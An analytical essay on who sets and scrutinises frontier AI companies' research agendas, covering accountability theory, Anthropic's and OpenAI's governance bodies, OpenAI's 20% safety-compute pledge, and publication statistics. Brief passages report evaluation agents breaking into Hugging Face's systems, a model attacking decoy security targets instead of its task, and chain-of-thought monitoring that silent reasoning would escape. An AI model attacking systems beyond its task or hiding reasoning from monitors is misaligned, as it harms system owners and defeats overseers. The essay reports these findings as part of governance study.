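# Outside scrutiny of frontier AI research agendas, and who sets them

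## What a research agenda is, and what it means to hold a company to account for it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Microsoft, Meta and several companies in China also train large models of their own. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI legislation). A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

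Each of these companies has a research agenda, which is its set of choices about what to research, which methods to use, what order to work in, and how much computing power and staff to assign. People inside the companies make these choices, which determine which AI systems come next. Outside scrutiny is examination by people the company does not employ, who can report what they find. It mostly begins when a model is finished or nearly finished.

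### Five kinds of choice

A research agenda starts from goals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set two that concern research itself: an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both are steps in automating AI research, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. Anthropic appears to have a similar aim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI) to be the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is one reader's interpretation of a long legal document, whereas Altman announced his dates himself.

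A research agenda also includes choices about methods and model designs. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide what earns a high score. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes changing the company's scoring to catch and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. Model design also affects monitoring. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI's monitoring systems read that reasoning where they can. Those systems would have less to read if a model were designed to reason without writing anything down.

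The third choice is how to split computing power and staff. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It has to divide its computing power between developing models and running Claude for paying customers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can signal how fast a company is automating its own research. They also recognize that a company has reasons to keep these figures private, since they could reveal its strategy, and rivals who saw such a shift might feel compelled to speed up their own work.

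A research agenda also includes decisions about what share of resources goes to safety and what priority safety work gets. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). Because that percentage is relative only to the monitored work, it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's whole research budget goes to safety. When the company had to move paused research into more secure computing environments, it decided to move safety and alignment work first (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight).

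Last, a company decides what to publish and when. It usually publishes a system card, a document about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies sometimes publish earlier than they must. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and a large jump in the model's hacking ability, before releasing it.

### From training to release

A model passes through roughly four stages, though they overlap in practice.

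| Stage | What happens | Research choices that fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company picks a target, books computing power and designs the model and its training tasks | Goals; methods and model design; the first split of computing power and staff |
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, change step by step; engineers save checkpoints (copies of the model at one point in training) and test them | Changes of method; whether to enlarge, delay or halt a run; how much monitoring and safety testing to pay for |
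| Internal deployment | The company uses the model in its own work, often before the public can | Which research the model may do, and with how much human review; how much computing power internal use gets |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | What to publish; which abilities to open, and to whom |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, describes a company's release of a model as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier decisions it lists include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, and which incidents to class as minor.

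OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this sequence. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, and slowed the model's development. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra's system card describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, which is a gate between the second and third stages. Customers got access only after all these steps. OpenAI made all these decisions itself, and the public learned of the two-week pause from the company's own post.

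Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available only inside the company that built them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged tasks such as AI research, evaluation or the generation of training data, even if customers can also buy it. The second definition is more useful for questions about research agendas, because a model sold to the public can also be writing the code for its successor.

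This stage matters partly because it affects the first. A model in internal use may write experimental code or launch training runs, so Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release, since how a company uses its models in-house shapes which products exist later, and how soon. Internal use is also harder to observe. A released model has users who complain, researchers who probe it and journalists who write about it, while news of an internal model comes from the company, when it chooses to share it. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Since then, California's act has required large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but those summaries are confidential. The act defines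 "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until the last stage.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens defines accountability in a way that can be used to test an arrangement. A decision-maker must be obliged to explain and justify its actions to another body, which Bovens calls the forum. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the decision-maker to face consequences. People often use the word more broadly, to mean openness or simply good conduct.

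Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of a consequence, because without it there is only "non-committal provision of information". The consequence can be a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or just public embarrassment on television. The forum need not impose it directly. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, typically exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

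By this standard, transparency alone is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine what the company discloses. Consultation is not enough either, because although people contribute their views before a decision, the decision-maker does not have to justify the result to them or face consequences if the justification is poor.

A system card is an explanation addressed to whoever downloads it. California's act makes part of this reporting compulsory, and a company can face civil penalties for failing to report, for making false statements or, if it is a large developer, for not following its own published safety framework. But a company could meet all of these duties without ever having to justify its choice of research goal to anyone.

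Medical devices are a useful comparison. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's conditions to six arrangements for governing AI and rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "strong" on accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost says, but the agency does have these powers.

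Bovens's definition of accountability only partly suits research, because it has the actor explain its conduct after the fact. Unlike a faulty device, which a regulator can recall, a discovery about how to train a more capable model cannot be withdrawn once a company's researchers have made it and their rivals have worked out that it is possible. For choices about such research, the most important consequence is a veto, which has to come before the work is done.

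### To see, to question, to stop

Outsiders can hold three levels of power over a company's research. The lowest is the power to see information, whether in a public system card or a confidential filing. The next is the power to question the company, which includes getting an answer, challenging it, and saying publicly that it is inadequate. The highest is stop authority, the power to halt a piece of work.

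Many outsiders can see some of what an AI company is doing, but fewer can question the company about it. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic written and spoken questions about a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and how Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR. Anthropic had agreed to this, so METR had less power than a regulator with the right to demand an answer.

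The power to stop is much rarer. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop", and that no laboratory, as far as they can see, has yet described who outside the company could stop anything. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators an employee's access, which raises the first grade of power and perhaps the second. OpenAI had already decided to delay the release of Astra when it told the government. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

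The lower grades are still worth having, because an evaluator who can only publish may prompt a parliamentary inquiry or frighten investors, much as the audit offices Bovens describes work through parliaments. But that route is slow and depends on somebody else choosing to act, and the research continues in the meantime.

### Two questions

Outsiders can use any of these powers to pursue two questions. One is whether a company is doing its research safely. The other is whether that research should be done at all, done now, or done by this company.

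Whether an AI system is safe and why a company should build it are separate questions, but they are easily confused, partly because there is such good material on the first. *Path to Astra* answers the safety question in detail. OpenAI built decoy targets into a simulated hacking test to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, so an outsider might want them repeated, but they are the right kind of evidence about safety. The post has only a few lines on why the company should build a system with such abilities, citing broad access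 to the benefits of AI and help for those who defend computer networks.

Suppose a company called Larkfield decides to build a system that can design and train its own successors, so that within three years the company will need no human researchers. Larkfield cuts the system off from the internet, monitors every run, and gives outside evaluators full access and a contractual right to halt training if they find a danger. The evaluators find two dangers and halt training, which delays the project by four months. Larkfield fixes both faults, and the evaluators publicly confirm that the fixes work. A legislative committee then questions the chief executive about the tests for a day, and she answers every question and provides the raw data.

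Larkfield has answered the first question about as fully as any company could. Nobody has asked her whether AI research should run without human researchers, whether the change should come in three years or thirty, who gains if one firm gets there first, or what else the computing power could have been used for. Even if the evaluators had asked, they could not have acted on the answers, because their contract let them halt training only because of a danger.

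Answering the first question, whether the work is safe, doesn't settle the second, whether it should be done, unless "safe" has a very broad meaning. California's act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Larkfield's system could pose no such risk and still give one company a degree of power over the economy that most people would never have agreed to. If nobody can make the research safe, nobody should do it, at least for now, but a finding that it is safe removes only one objection. An outsider can therefore hold the highest grade of power over the first question, as Larkfield's evaluators did, and none over the second.

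## How frontier AI companies choose what to research

Larkfield's chief executive chose her goal before any evaluator arrived, and real companies work in much the same order. A handful of founders and senior scientists pick the direction, limited mostly by computing power, money and whoever elects the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up bodies to guard a public mission, whose formal powers could extend to the research agenda.

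### Founders and chief scientists

At Anthropic, the people who direct the research also control the largest block of votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the current jobs of the company's seven founders. Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela is president, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Christopher Olah leads interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute. When the company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, the seven received one special share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to cast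 them. Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah could therefore decide without the other three.

A chief science officer can start a project without a shareholder vote. The special share matters when someone outside objects. If every other shareholder backed a proposal to stop automating AI research, they would have 49.9% of the votes, just short of a majority.

Founders' influence on priorities is also the easiest to observe. Altman publicly announced OpenAI's target dates for an automated researcher. Anthropic's founders changed their own research priorities by leaving OpenAI in 2020 and starting a company with a different view of AI safety.

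### Computing power

An experiment can't run until someone assigns chips to it. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Altman and the head of the applications business split the company's chips between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. If the estimate is right, outsiders never saw what most of the research computing produced.

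Companies also have to buy computing years ahead. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which is slightly less than the next year's bill. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, and it must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mowshowitz. Such contracts give a company a strong reason to prefer research methods that turn large amounts of computing into better models, and they make it expensive to change direction.

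### Revenue and investors

Customers pay Anthropic according to how much they use its models. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than a tenth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers have no formal say over research, but they buy Claude for coding, research and analysis, and Anthropic sells more usage when a model can work longer on these tasks. A company needs the same abilities to automate its own research, so commercial demand and the founders' plan probably favor the same research.

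Revenue's influence on research is easier to see at Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been publicly traded since 2004. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's shift from a pure research laboratory to the home of Google's Gemini products.

Investors have little formal power at Anthropic. Public investors get one vote per Class A share, but the founders can outvote all of them combined. Strategic partners mostly hold shares with no general vote. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and three chip companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Several of these investors also sell Anthropic the chips and cloud capacity it depends on, which probably gives them more influence than a vote would.

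Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company also says in the filing that it might delay or abandon commercial opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

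Mowshowitz finds the prospectus less firm. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does the same. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, so lawyers have reason to keep promises out of it. Still, shareholders have no vote that could hold Amodei to his promise.

Shareholders in a listed company can at least ask questions. At Meta, activist shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years while the company resisted them. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, they could only put the issue on the agenda. The financial cost came later, from outside these meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

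### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. It added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares and uses it to elect four of the seven directors, whom it can also remove. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

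The trust influences research indirectly. It picks directors, the directors pick the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff pick the research. The powers listed in the prospectus don't include dismissing the chief executive directly. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expects trustees to attend to long-range issues, such as making sure that leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. That example is about doing the research safely. The trust's legal purpose is the same as the company's, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Trustees who concluded that nobody should build a certain kind of advanced AI could argue that responsible development rules it out, but the purpose they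 must serve is based on the assumption that Anthropic will develop advanced AI.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can block anything by itself. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says it can block important decisions, under terms the company has not disclosed. Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to receive notice of certain actions. One such action is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a pseudonymous writer who has read the company's certificate of incorporation. On loops's interpretation, the trust gets notice so that it can act through its directors, which would make its veto indirect. The trust agreement could give the trust more power, but it was not public in early October 2026, and neither was a voting agreement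 that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

The trust's best-documented use of its power is appointing board members. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, and this advice could change a research priority without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

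The trust also hasn't always used its majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left six directors, three of them the trust's, so the board could split evenly, and loops points out that the chief executive breaks a tie. Amodei could therefore have won a vote that split along those lines during those months.

The stock-market listing increased the founders' power more than the public's. Before it, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' 50.1% now lets them fill every seat that the trust doesn't. The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according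 to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up a separate board committee on safety and risk.

Anthropic designed the trust so that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders could now overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. Employees get a special class of share that votes only on limited matters, so in a dispute over the direction of research, the founders couldn't simply vote out the trust's directors, and much would depend on what the staff thought. The founders' special share lapses once most of them have left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

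### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. It can therefore replace the people who choose the chief executive, and so indirectly change what the company researches. At the time of the restructuring, though, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

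Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. The terms also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays to a release. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee acts often, has never needed to act, or is afraid to. A halt to a release also comes at the last of the four stages, after the company has chosen its goal and done most of the research.

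OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its highest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board didn't present the dismissal as a dispute over research priorities, but the outcome suggests that a board can't enforce a decision about research if the researchers and the company's largest investor refuse to accept it.

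A stock-market listing of OpenAI would not necessarily end the Foundation's control, because its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns. The Foundation's financial stake is a bigger worry. It held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so its ability to fund charitable work rises and falls with OpenAI's value, which the market would price daily after a listing. If the Foundation halted a profitable line of research, its endowment would shrink. Anthropic's trust doesn't have this conflict, because its special share carries no right to profits.

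### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years. This was an unusually exact public statement of the share of a company's resources that would go to safety research.

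Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. He didn't say what percentage it received, though people often quote him as saying that OpenAI broke its pledge to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Unnamed sources told Fortune more directly that the team never got close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

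Five US senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would honour the commitment. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the whole organisation over multiple years, and Altman said much the same in a public post. The original pledge was to give one research programme a share of a fixed stock of computing power, but the company was now describing a share of a growing total that could go to anything it counted as safety.

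Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The original pledge would come to 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company used 200 units in 2026, those 5 would be 2.5% of the year's total, while the restated pledge would require 40. But the company could meet the restated pledge with filters for ChatGPT and tests before each release, and use none of the 40 units for research on controlling much more capable systems.

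To check the original pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing capacity OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, including capacity ordered but not yet received. They would also have needed records of what each project used and a rule for deciding which projects counted as safety work. That is hard to decide even in good faith, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI also had until July 2027 to deliver, so even if the team got almost nothing in its first ten months, the company could say that the rest was still to come.

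The senators could ask for the figures, but they did not obtain them, and no penalty followed. OpenAI's 2026 figure of roughly 20% for monitoring measures something else, so it doesn't show whether the company kept the first pledge.

### Which safety topics companies publish on

Researchers lack figures for computing and staff, so they have tried to reconstruct research agendas from published papers. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

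Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Most of the testing took place before release. The researchers had AI models review the testing papers and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens once people use a system. Companies had little influence on research into ethics and bias, which universities dominated.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words connected with particular risks and settings. The table shows their counts, and the last two columns give rates calculated from those counts, because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

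| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy (including hallucinations and coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour (including persuasion, flattery and addiction) | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
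| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

These topics account for about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of systems in use. The rates support that conclusion for medicine and misinformation, where universities published well over twice as much as a share of their papers, but not for persuasion and flattery, which universities neglected almost as badly. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice when a model makes things up, so one would expect this pattern if commercial interest guided the choice of topics, but there are so few papers that a handful more from either group could change it.

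The causes Strauss and colleagues point to are commercial incentives and the belief, widespread among the field's founders, that catastrophic risks from the models themselves take priority over everyday harms. Both are plausible, but the counts can't distinguish between them, because testing a model before release is equally useful to a company that fears catastrophe and one that fears embarrassment.

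The search also had gaps. The main database held nothing from Anthropic, so the researchers collected its papers and OpenAI's from the companies' websites, but they didn't do this for Meta. They left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests for persuasion and misuse. The search would also have missed any paper that used different terms for these topics.

### What paper counts leave out

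A count of publications gives the same weight to a paper that took a graduate student a month and one that occupied a large cluster of chips for half a year. If a company published ten papers on interpretability that used a thousandth of its computing budget, and none on the method of automated research that used a third, a count of its papers would make its agenda look devoted to safety.

A lack of published papers on a topic is just as hard to interpret. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, but every large company that runs a chatbot filters its output, so the companies are doing this work without publishing it. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention a press report that it might be holding research back for competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory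 has dropped a topic or made it secret. Paper counts are therefore better evidence of what the public can learn from companies than of what the companies work on.

### Industry's share of AI research

Companies used to play a smaller part in the field. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences to find out what changed after 2012, when a program trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and researchers suddenly had reason to want far more computing power. They estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this change, using conferences in other parts of computer science that it had hardly affected.

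By that estimate, the large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide partly to computing power, because their analysis of the papers' text showed that the large firms concentrated on deep learning, the method that needs the most computing power. This explanation is less certain than the counts, since firms were also hiring professors away and had data that universities lacked.

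The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that hardware works like a lottery, in which ideas that suit the available chips get pursued and others wait. If she is right, companies influence research even at universities that never work with them, because the companies largely decide which hardware and methods receive investment.

More recent figures show industry further ahead in building models than in writing papers. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, a yearly statistical survey of the field, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, while universities remained the largest source of the hundred most-cited papers. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies' 1,527 papers had about 120,000 citations, while the six universities' 3,578 papers had about 79,000. The two results are compatible because the AI Index covers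 universities worldwide and research well beyond generative AI.

### The case for industry research

Defenders of industry research reply that companies have produced results that universities could not. Citation figures give them some support. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%), which counts against the view that companies leave safety to others.

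Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, an approach that later helped turn language models into usable assistants. Anthropic argues more generally that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, which depends on commercial success. This argument is convincing for research on abilities that only the newest models have, but less so for topics such as bias in medical advice, which a university hospital may be better placed to study.

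Citations measure attention, and papers about products people use attract more of it. Strauss and colleagues caution that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies then refine. Universities may be unable to do some research only because they can't afford it. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that governments might provide a national research cloud to give universities some of the computing they lack. Until someone builds one on a large scale, nobody can say how much of the companies' lead comes from talent and organisation and how much from computing.

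Some of the most useful research needs both an AI company and outside researchers. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. MIT ran a four-week trial with nearly a thousand participants, and OpenAI used software to analyse almost 40 million conversations. A university could have run the trial without OpenAI, but not the analysis, because OpenAI alone decides who may examine the conversations and for what purpose.

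## Arguments over who should choose

Control of votes, computing power and data explains who chooses a company's research, but not who should choose it. People have argued that the choice should belong to the researchers who do the work, the owners who pay for it, the public, the people who bear the risk, or governments. Several of these arguments are decades old and were made about universities or weapons laboratories, so they need testing against companies that work in secret with private money.

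### Researchers

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, made the classic case for leaving the choice to scientists. He compares science to a group assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in a hurry. The group works fastest when all the helpers can see the puzzle, because each new piece shows the others what they can do next. Published results do the same for scientists. If each helper instead works alone on a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together, and if one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person could.

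Polanyi's argument comes to this:

1. Science advances by steps that nobody can predict, so nobody can plan the route in advance.
2. The whole effort goes best if the person most competent to take each step decides on it.
3. Scientists can find the steps that suit them by following what others publish. No central authority can do it for them, because no single mind understands more than a tiny fraction of science.
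4. Scientists should therefore choose their own problems, and an authority that directed them would bring progress almost to a standstill.

In his account, scientists can't simply do as they please, because their colleagues judge whether their work is plausible, valuable and original. These judgements determine who gets jobs, publication and grants. Each scientist can assess a few neighbouring fields, and these overlaps connect all of science. The public supports this arrangement but has no say in these decisions.

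Some of Polanyi's evidence comes from his own experience. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society circulated its recommendations, including one for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Nobody at Manchester passed this advice on to Polanyi, though he was a professor of chemistry there. He took this as proof that a central body can't improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the recommendations weren't binding, so the episode may show only that universities ignore advice they don't have to take.

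Secrecy removes the mechanism that Polanyi's third premise depends on. A company that keeps its results to itself is like a helper working alone on a share of the pieces, which is Polanyi's example of how to fail. *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the philosopher Philip Kitcher's 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, describes a related benefit of openness. Kitcher imagines chemists competing for a prize to work out the structure of an important molecule, by either a promising method or a risky one. Even if they care only about the prize, some will choose the risky method because the promising one is crowded. But they can do this only if they know which methods the others are using. AI companies that hide their methods may all choose the same one without knowing it.

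The other difficulty is central direction. At OpenAI, two executives divide the research computing among projects, which is roughly what Polanyi warned against. By his reasoning such companies should be bad at research, yet their papers are among the most cited in the field. Perhaps they draw on decades of open work and give their staff more freedom than an organisation chart suggests. Or perhaps building a more capable model is closer to engineering, where the target is known in advance, than to the discovery Polanyi had in mind. He acknowledged that he had set aside industrial and government laboratories. His argument supports thousands of independent scientists who publish, so a chief executive can't use it. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) recommends taking his warnings about economic influence on science seriously while moderating his main conclusions.

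Polanyi's best-known example of unpredictability also weakens his argument. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb provided one seven months later. But a secret, centrally directed government project had been building the bomb for years, so some people could easily have named that use. And if scientists can't foresee what their discoveries will lead to, they can't foresee the harm either, which is a reason for someone else to watch for it.

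Michael Polanyi accepted that outsiders could stop research: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He thought people might conceivably want to stop whole branches of research one day. He objected to steering scientists towards chosen results, so someone who wanted to halt a particular line of AI research could accept nearly all of his argument.

### Owners

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the standard defence of owners in a 1970 magazine essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that a company's money belongs to its shareholders and that its executives work for them. Executives should therefore do what the shareholders want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who spends company money on a public cause is in effect taxing the shareholders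 and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected to do either. Citizens who want companies to behave differently can change the law. Applied to research, this argument means that owners should choose the projects, within limits set by legislatures.

Owners have money at stake, so they have a reason to abandon unproductive work. And since there are many companies, one committee's mistake doesn't stop everyone from pursuing a line of research.

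The largest AI companies don't fit this picture well, however, because control of them isn't tied to how much someone has invested. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. Investors accepted these terms, so they have little reason to complain. But the founders' right to choose then rests on a contract with investors that the other people affected by the research never signed. Friedman's objection to executives who pursue public causes also applies to Anthropic, which warns its shareholders that it may act against their financial interests.

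Owners don't bear all the losses, either, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company worth $100 billion considers a project with a 90% chance of doubling its value and a 10% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt it. The shareholders' expected profit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or $80 billion. For society as a whole, the expected loss is 0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 100, or $110 billion. Friedman would answer that the law should forbid such a project or make the company insure against it. That is fair, but legislators can't write the rule if they don't know that anyone is planning the project.

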